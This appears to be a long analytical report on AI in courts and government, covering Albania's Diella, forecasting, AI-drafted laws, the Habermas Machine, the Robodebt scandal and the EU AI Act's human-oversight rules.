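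Judges in the trial kept the power to decide, and their rulings remained open to appeal. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine a further step they call "simulated judgments", in which an LLM helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. Brazil's rules similarly allow judges to use AI for support, but AI may not decide by itself, and the judge remains fully responsible for the ruling. Brazil's National Council of Justice set up a working group on generative AI that included the federal judge Isabela Ferrari, a co-author of Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025).

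An AI draft could still influence the ruling, for the same reasons that doctors may approve an AI's prescriptions too readily. Appeals would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes if the higher court used the same model, because the model might well repeat its error. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model for sentencing. The court would then avoid depending on a company that might appear before it, but every court in the country would be more likely to use the same system.

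### Private arbitration

AI may first decide whole cases in arbitration, where parties agree by contract to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now leads the American Arbitration Association. As chief justice, she reviewed complaints that judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. A program could at least check that a decision covers every point raised. The association's AI arbitrator started with construction disputes that need only documents. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect.

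In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus.ai, a machine they built to automate the whole arbitration process. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the product, so the claim about quality needs independent testing. The price could still attract companies with many small disputes, some of which now go unresolved because arbitration costs more than the sum at stake.

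Mistakes are harder to correct in arbitration than in court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, US courts can set aside an arbitrator's decision for reasons such as fraud, bias or exceeding the arbitrator's powers under the contract, but usually not because the arbitrator misread the law. If GPT-5's perfect score on the car-accident case held up in real disputes, that accuracy would be most valuable in arbitration. If it did not, a company that lost because the software misinterpreted its contract would probably have to pay, unless the contract provided for an appeal.

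## Albania's AI minister and tests of AI on policy work

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister, Diella ("sun" in Albanian), as a member of his new cabinet. According to The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. More than a year later, Diella is still mainly a chatbot that helps people use government services online. There is no public evidence that it has awarded a contract.

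Diella therefore reveals little about how well AI can govern. Tests of separate parts of policy work are more informative. Those parts include predicting what a policy would do, drafting the text, reconciling people who disagree, and choosing the policy's aims. AI now predicts events very well and drafts competently, and it has helped small groups find common ground. Choosing aims is different because there is no answer key for checking the choice.

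### From chatbot to cabinet

Enio Kaso, who led the work on Diella at Albania's National Agency for Information Society, described its history in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). The agency added an LLM assistant to e-Albania, the government's online portal, in late 2023. Since April 2025, people have also been able to ask the assistant for digitally sealed documents, such as marriage certificates, which it delivers within seconds.

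Use of Diella has grown quickly. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* cites figures from the cabinet's website of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 sealed documents by September 2025. By November 2026, the totals had passed 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Judging by these numbers, the service seems useful, but issuing a certificate from an existing record requires almost no judgement about policy.

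Rama wanted Diella to do a much harder job, removing corruption from procurement (the state's buying of goods and services). Albania plans to join the European Union, and corruption is one of the main obstacles. An official can rig a tender without touching the bids, for example by requiring an ambulance to have a feature that only one dealer's model has, or by setting a deadline too short for anyone who had not heard about the contract in advance.

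Kaso said the agency planned to use AI to draft the terms of a tender, set the criteria for who may bid, and estimate the maximum price from earlier contracts and from tax and customs data. Software has no relatives among the bidders, so this could prevent some common kinds of cheating. However, people still choose the data and the instructions, and someone who secretly changed them could influence thousands of tenders at once. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, who has faced accusations of corruption, asked "Who will control Diella?", Channels TV reported.

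The question became more awkward when prosecutors began investigating the agency that built Diella. 24 Ore's *OCCRP* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, into suspicions that the agency's leaders rigged tenders. No court has convicted them, and the suspect contracts do not include Diella's development. Still, an anti-corruption system needs protection from both the people who run it and the officials who use it.

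### What Diella has decided

The government's description of Diella's powers has changed. Lajmi i Fundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale* reports that Rama originally expected AI to handle 95% of procurement, leaving an official to add the final signature. In March 2026 he still wanted most of the process to run without people, but promised that the relevant committees would always make the final decision, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*.

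Both versions keep a human in the loop, but the person's job could be very different. A committee that compared the bids itself might notice that the AI had misread one, while an official who was given a finished file to sign might approve nearly everything, as doctors may do with an AI's prescriptions.

So far Diella has produced little for anyone to sign. DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and quoted the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj as calling it "just a chatbot". The government's own timetable supports this. In Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, a transcript from May 2026, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had just approved them, and that Albania was now "ready to move into the phase of building" the system.

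Rama described a system that would collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registries, so that officials could no longer tamper with them, and would then help to write specifications and evaluate bids. In NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), he set 2027 as the target for finishing the reform. Work on the system was only beginning in November 2026, when he presented a new model of centralised procurement, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI, Gjoni, which would handle particular steps while Diella oversaw the procedure. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that losing bidders could check every page by hand.

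That assurance matters because DW also found that the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. A losing bidder who can read the file might discover that the AI overlooked a certificate, but a bias toward large companies would be harder to detect because it would only show up across many tenders.

### The constitutional challenge

The opposition objected that a program cannot be a minister. Thirty-nine Democratic Party members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees made Rama responsible for the creation and functioning of the "virtual minister". They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. President Bajram Begaj had earlier stopped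 short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked him about the constitution, Courthouse News reported.

On 8 October 2026, the court rejected the request without deciding whether the appointment was constitutional. It published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the court found two procedural obstacles. The decrees gave instructions to one person, the prime minister, so the court could not review them as general rules. The members also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown that anyone had taken away one of their powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* likewise stresses that the ruling did not confirm the appointment as constitutional.

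The judges nevertheless described Diella as a computer program with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. This reasoning is somewhat circular. The opposition had argued that Diella could not be a minister because it failed those rules, and the court answered that it did not have to meet them because it was not a minister. Meanwhile, the cabinet's own website had called it the "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

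Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to decide the substance of the case, and argued that a minister must be a real person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also said that presenting software as a minister is more than a choice of image and conflicts with the law on how the government is organised. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had decided more than it needed to. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), this judge would have stopped after finding that the decrees were not general rules.

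The majority said that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official to whom the law gives the power remains answerable for what the AI does with it. The court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against bias, and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data. Kaso had similarly said that responsibility would remain with the person who accepts Diella's suggestion.

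So if the planned system wrongly excluded a bidder, the contracting official would have to answer for it, and Rama would be responsible for how the whole system was set up. Responsibility is clearer here than in Utah's prescription pilot, where liability remains unsettled.

### The Emirates and Ukraine

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a role in making laws without calling it a minister. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to connect the country's federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services. AI would use this information to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. Officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. In June 2025 the government also announced that a National AI System would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member without a vote.

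Speed measures the process of lawmaking rather than its results, and more of it may not be desirable. A 70% time saving would be useful if a legislature is slow because lawyers are searching for conflicting clauses, which AI could do faster. It could be harmful if the legislature is slow because the people whom a law would affect are still objecting to it.

Ukraine is trying a more modest use of AI. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that the acting digital minister, Oleksandr Borniakov, has described a test in which AI automatically reviews government decisions. For each decision, the system produces a table showing who would gain, such as the state, a financial or industrial group, or a single company. It also rates the effect on citizens and on businesses as positive, neutral or negative. It might warn, for example, that a new regulation would benefit businesses but harm ordinary people.

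The ministry wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to receive a short AI brief on every bill and cabinet decision before they approve it. It accepts that the results are not yet fully reliable and insists that a person will always make the final decision.

Of the three programmes, Ukraine's would be the easiest to check. Researchers could give the system old decisions whose beneficiaries later became known, mix in harmless ones, and count how often it identified the right company. They would also need to count false alarms, because a minister who received a warning about every decision would soon stop reading the warnings. The part about citizens would be harder to score, since a single rating of "negative" doesn't show who would lose or by how much.

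### Predicting events and predicting effects

AI's strongest results in policy work come from forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, in which people and programs answer the same forecasting questions about politics, economics and other news. An AI won the cup in 2026. Tournament questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the system's training data, as they could be in a diagnosis test on recorded cases.

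The scoring rewards forecasters whose confidence is usually justified. On each question, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average for the other forecasters, and multiplies the result by 100. Suppose everyone else gives a ceasefire a 60% chance and one entrant gives it 80%. The entrant gains about 29 points if the ceasefire happens (100 × ln(0.8/0.6)) and loses about 69 if it does not (100 × ln(0.2/0.4)).

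First place is impressive, but it is only one tournament, and the winner of a large field has usually had some luck as well as skill. The format also suits a program, because entrants collect points across dozens of questions and can revise their forecasts as news arrives. A program can do this every hour, far more often than a person with a job. A government might value such frequent updating, but it would not mean that the AI understood any one conflict better than a specialist.

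A group's combined forecast is also harder to beat than most of its members' forecasts. In October 2025, a group of superforecasters was still ahead of the best LLM on ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute. The group's Brier score (an average of squared errors, so lower is better) was 0.081, and the LLM's was 0.101. That comparison is now a year old, and the result of the 2026 cup suggests that the gap has narrowed or closed.

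Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist who runs experiments on AI in government, proposes geopolitical forecasting as a hard test of political reasoning. Forecasting is a good test of one kind of reasoning, since tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen. But a minister needs to know what would happen under each of several policies, only one of which the government will adopt.

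Suppose forecasters expect unemployment to be 5% next year if the government raises the minimum wage and 6% if it doesn't. Governments tend to raise minimum wages when the economy is doing well, so the forecasters may be treating the decision as a sign of good times. Both forecasts could be accurate even if the policy reduces employment, so the minister should not conclude from them that raising the wage would create jobs. A forecasting tournament could not expose this mistake, because it can score only the forecast for the policy the government chose.

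### Drafting

Some lawmakers already use AI to help write legislation. The Free Systems essay mentions a member of the US Congress who finds Claude invaluable for outlining bills. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had submitted the text without telling his colleagues its source.

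The episode shows that an LLM could write an acceptable local law three years ago, but not that the law was good. ChatGPT drafted the text, and elected councillors voted it into law. They could have rejected it for any reason.

The drafter of a long document can make many choices that nobody notices. If a law offers help to "families", an AI might define the word to include or exclude grandparents who are raising a child. Reviewers can check a draft for contradictions and conflicts with existing law, but these checks do not show whether the law helps the right families.

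An AI that advises people how to vote on a draft can also be swayed by the draft's wording. In an experiment described in the same essay, an AI's recommendations on shareholder votes closely matched those of professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them. Anyone who knew which phrases swayed parliament's AI could put them in every bill they drafted. An average accuracy score on ordinary proposals would not reveal this weakness, because nobody wrote those proposals to fool the system.

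### Reconciling views

The best-known experiments on political agreement used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is designed to write a statement that a divided group can support. Tessler and colleagues reported the experiments, which had 5,734 participants in all, in *Science* in 2024.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM reads the opinions and writes several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group. The members then criticise the leading statement, the LLM uses their criticisms to write new versions, and the members choose between them.

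Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the discussion. The researchers analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting opinions while still respecting the majority. They got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

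A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest lead. The mediators were not professionals and worked only in writing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the machine would fare against an experienced negotiator who can talk to each side in private. The machine's more important advantage may be scale. It can serve thousands of small groups at once, and no government could hire that many mediators.

Critics have raised more basic problems. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, pointed out that a minority might be too small to influence the statement yet suffer most from the result. She also noted that participants had no chance to build empathy by explaining their feelings to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a mistake.

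One could also object to the name, because for Habermas a fair agreement comes from people giving each other reasons and answering them. In these experiments, people wrote to a machine, which wrote back to all of them. Their views may have moved closer together without anyone having to answer an opponent's argument.

It can be easier to agree on a statement than on a decision. Nearly everybody could endorse "The government should support growth and protect the poorest", but that wouldn't help a finance minister with money for only one programme decide what to fund. A harder test would have groups divide a fixed budget and then check a year later, once some of them had lost money, whether they still accepted the result.

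AI systems do not automatically reconcile their own differences well. The Free Systems essay describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals were asked to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they accomplished almost nothing of substance. This was one small experiment, and better rules might have prevented the failure. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, worked within a procedure that people had designed, with a fixed question and a fixed number of rounds, which may explain some of its success.

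### Why success in government is hard to score

Albania's procurement reform shows how hard it would be to tell whether an AI had governed well. A tender with a single bidder is a common warning sign of corruption. In the May transcript, Rama reported that 23.5% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, and that Albanian tenders attracted an average of 3.7 bidders, compared with 3.2 in the EU. These figures predate the AI system, so they are not evidence that it works.

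If the share fell from 23.5% to 18% after the AI came into use, the government would probably credit Diella. But Albania has also moved tenders out of the ministries and into a central purchasing body, and it is changing its rules to satisfy the EU. Either change could also have caused the fall, and no one can observe what the share would have been with those changes but without the AI.

Researchers can use neighbouring countries to estimate what would have happened without the reforms. If the share fell by 5.5 points in Albania and by 3 points in similar neighbouring countries over the same years, they might credit the reforms with the remaining 2.5 points. This assumes that Albania would otherwise have followed the same path as its neighbours, which nobody can confirm. The comparison also would not separate the effect of the AI from that of the other reforms.

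The government could test AI better on this particular task. The central purchasing body is to manage thousands of procedures, so it could randomly choose which tenders to prepare with AI and compare prices, numbers of bidders and complaints. The trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts used a similar method with judges. But the largest government decisions usually can't be tested this way because they affect everybody at once, as a new constitution or a different exchange rate would.

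The results of a government decision can also take longer to appear than the government lasts. A road contract that looks cheap in 2027 may prove expensive when the surface breaks up in 2033. By then the ministers will probably have changed, and the company may have closed. The AI will also have changed, so a final verdict on the 2027 version would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use it.

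Measures can become misleading once people know about them. If the government judged Diella by the share of tenders with a single bidder, companies could arrange for a friendly firm to submit a second bid that was meant to lose. The share would fall while collusion increased. The number of corruption cases would also be unreliable, because a fall could mean that officials had become more honest or that investigators had become less effective.

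Even with perfect data, people would disagree about what counts as success. A contract could go to the cheapest bidder, to a small local company that employs people in a poor region, or to an expensive supplier whose ambulances last longer. A government can write its priorities into the tender for an AI to apply consistently, but it is much less clear how the AI could discover what those priorities should be.

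### Choosing aims

Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and an AI forecasts their effects perfectly. Policy A would raise the country's total income by 4% but leave the income of the poorest fifth unchanged. Policy B would raise total income by 2% and the income of the poorest fifth by 5%.

One simple way to choose is to give each result a weight. If total income has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the income of the poorest fifth has a weight of 1 − w. The scores are then:

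- Policy A: 4w + 0(1 − w) = 4w
- Policy B: 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w

Policy A scores higher only if 4w is greater than 5 − 3w, which means w must be greater than 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Weight on total income (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | B |
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | A |

Two ministers could accept every number in the forecast and still disagree, because one would set w at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. A better forecast would not resolve their disagreement, since neither minister is wrong about the facts.

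Forecasts still matter. If a better forecast showed that B would raise total income by 3% instead of 2%, B's score would become 5 − 2w, and A would score higher only if w were greater than 5/6. A minister with a weight of 0.8 should then switch from A to B. If B turned out to do nothing for the poorest fifth, A would be at least as good on both counts, and the weights would no longer matter. Many political disputes are partly about facts, and an AI that forecast the effects of policies well could settle some of them.

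An AI could not use the same skill to settle the rest. Borniakov's ministry suggests that an AI could one day propose a budget that delivers 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. That calculation would be useful, but people have already chosen the three goals. If no budget could meet them all, somebody would have to decide which to give up, and perhaps whether pensions should have been among the goals.

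An AI might instead use weights chosen by citizens. If three citizens chose weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the first two would prefer B, so B would win a vote by two to one. But the average weight is 0.75, which is above 5/7, so a government that used the average would choose A. Somebody would still have to tell the AI whether to count votes or average the weights, even if it had every citizen's exact weight.

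## Robodebt and the legal duty of human oversight

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation to claim that it had overpaid hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and it demanded the money back. Many of them owed nothing. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

Robodebt used a simple rule, not advanced AI. It was not trained on data, and its central step was a division anyone could do on paper. But for a time its decisions took effect without anyone checking them, and the government kept using the method for years despite repeated warnings. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent similar failures by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI. Critics doubt that people can provide it, and oversight gets harder when the system is better at the work than the person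 overseeing it.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients report their income every two weeks. The tax office has employers' figures, but often only for the whole year. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records.

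Robodebt treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient proved otherwise. The government planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The department told recipients to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period of employment and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. Any excess became a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

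Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of A$26,000, and claims no benefit. From January to June she has no work and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight.

| Amounts per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
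| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The calculation turns 13 lawful payments into a debt of A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty. She owes nothing.

Averaging would have done no harm if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, or if the software had data showing that she worked only until December. But employers could report the whole financial year as the period of employment, even for a shorter job. An expert who advised the commission explained in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. This is especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

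Before the scheme began, the department had evidence that the method was inaccurate. A summary of the commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out manually. The figure does not show how large the differences were or how many went against the recipient, but it was reason enough to check averaged debts before sending them out.

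### How the department cut back review

The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Individual reviews by staff would have cost too much, so the department tried to keep recipients from contacting them. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters, and it sent letters to old addresses. Some of the supposed debts were about five years old, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months.

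In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond. The department went ahead anyway and by late 2016 was sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that nobody meaningfully intervened in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

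An official who applies an unlawful formula by hand produces the same unlawful debt as an automated system, so the lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* was only partly right to take the commission's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran a manual version of the scheme and still relied on the tax data when recipients did not respond. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but averaging continued until November 2019. The old system protected recipients because staff had to look for evidence of what people had actually earned.

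### Who was harmed

About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. Some took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two such deaths in which the family considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

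The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Repayment could not undo the stress, and some people had spent a lot of time proving that they owed nothing.

### Why it was unlawful and why warnings failed

The Social Security Act based benefits on a person's actual fortnightly income. An average income could support a debt if other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady wage, but it could not prove a debt by itself. Robodebt's penalties also had no sound basis, because an average does not show that somebody failed to report a change in income.

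Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned about averaging in 2014. Their department told the Department of Human Services that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then dismissed it with a false account of how the scheme had changed. The Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that Robodebt was legal.

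Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings, but it corrected only the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had asked for the advice left it in draft.

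The scheme ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. By then, the legal problem had been on file for almost five years. A more capable AI might have noticed it too, but officials who concealed their own lawyers' advice could have ignored a software warning just as easily.

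Holding individuals responsible took even longer. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

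### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who receives public benefits and helping judges apply the law. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

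Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act, whose preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, would fit it better because it restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not AI is involved.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

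- **Understand the system.** They must know its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. In a benefits office, they might need to know that it makes more mistakes about people with irregular pay.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act asks for awareness, which is weaker than resistance. An official can know all about the bias and still approve the last 50 files of the day without reading them.
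- **Interpret the output correctly.** If the system gives a claimant a score of 80, the official must know whether that means an 80% chance of an overpayment or only a higher score than 80% of other claimants.
- **Override it.** They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all in a particular case.
- **Stop it.** They must be able to halt the system in a safe state. For benefits, this should presumably mean that debt collection stops while payments continue, since freezing everyone's income would do more harm than most errors.

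Oversight must also suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. The maker can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to take. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop could be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law, although a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

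*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that, besides human oversight, the Act has requirements for risk management, data, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. But Article 14 does not set the proportion of errors an overseer must catch. It is easy to check that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether an official would notice a wrong debt requires an experiment.

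### Whether people can provide this oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, since an agency can have somebody sign each one.

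Green found that giving people real discretion often did not help either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding risk-assessment software when it recommended releasing defendants before trial. Some were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

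He also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a poor system look safe. An agency can buy the system, assign an official to supervise it, and blame that official when it fails.

His evidence shows that a human reviewer is not always a safeguard, though review sometimes works. In one study he cites, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of his other evidence concerns software that predicts risk, and reviewers may do better when they can check a fact, such as whether a payslip matches the claimed income.

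Doctors have made similar criticisms. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid lump and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the rating may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor is formally free to override it, but agreeing is easier and legally safer, because overriding means extra paperwork and the doctor could be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

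In June 2026 a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues called human-in-the-loop oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. According to Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they argue that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question AI properly, and that AI can spread existing inequalities on a very large scale. They add that a single reviewer may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For example, an AI might work well for women and for older patients overall but badly for older women from one ethnic minority.

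Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI's output as one opinion among several in a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use AI. Shifting liability would address the thyroid doctor's problem most directly. Treating AI's output as one opinion among several would be harder in places like the Kenyan clinics, where an officer often has no senior colleague to consult.

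Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, of Duke University's health system and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC, have proposed a more practical test. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the test requires reviewers to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the ability to intervene in practice.

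The conditions help explain why Robodebt's own staff could not stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worked out that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She told her managers and, in January 2017, the head of the department. She had the knowledge, but not the authority to change the method or the power to halt it. Article 14 covers knowledge and intervention well, and another article requires organisations to give overseers authority and support. Article 14 does not mention the time overseers need, though an official who must approve 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

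Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may be worse at the task than the AI. Such a reviewer can lower accuracy by overruling too many right answers, as the earlier formula for medical review showed. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people who trust a system more are less likely to notice its failures, so a more capable system may be harder to supervise.

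### What can replace approval of every case

Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should provide most of the oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing, with evidence that any human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start.

Robodebt is a difficult case for this proposal because institutions failed there too. Cabinet approved the scheme and the Ombudsman investigated it, but officials misled both. Publishing the justification would have made the deception harder, since outside lawyers objected to income averaging once they understood it. But an agency could still publish a false justification, so someone also needs to check how the system performs in use.

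#### Outcome audits and random samples

An outcome audit compares decisions with what later turns out to be true. The auditor does not have to be better than the AI at making those decisions. A doctor who could not have predicted which patients would have a stroke can still count how many did, and compare the result with that of a similar group treated differently.

Auditors who check only a sample can also spend far more time on each case. If a thorough check of a debt takes five hours, checking 20,000 a week would need about 2,700 full-time staff, while checking 200 would need 27. If the auditors found 10 wrong debts among those 200, the overall error rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. A much smaller sample would be enough to reveal a problem as large as Robodebt's. If 95% of averaged debts are wrong, a sample of ten will almost certainly contain at least seven wrong debts.

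Auditors must choose the sample at random, because complaints alone would miss people who never received the letter or who paid out of fear. They should also take extra cases from small groups. If 5% of claimants have irregular earnings, a sample of 200 would include only about ten, too few to reveal a moderate problem. Very rare errors need much larger samples or a reliable way for people to report harm.

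The auditor must also check decisions against the law and the facts, not just against the system's instructions. Robodebt's software could have done every income calculation without an arithmetic error and still produced unlawful debts. The commission recommended that the government publish the rules automated systems use, so that independent experts can examine them, and consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

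*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests how courts could encourage such audits in the United States, where federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Each agency would keep a file on the purpose, tests and versions of any AI it used in a decision. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited the AI against set standards. One audit could support thousands of decisions, so auditing could be much cheaper than reviewing each decision. But courts would have to be careful about how much they deferred, because a system that is right 98% of the time may still be wrong in the case before them.

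#### Appeals

That person needs a way to appeal. Appeals can catch mistakes that a sample misses, and claimants often have information that the system lacks, such as the date a job ended. To appeal, they need to know that a machine made the decision and why. The agency should also stop collecting the money while it considers the appeal.

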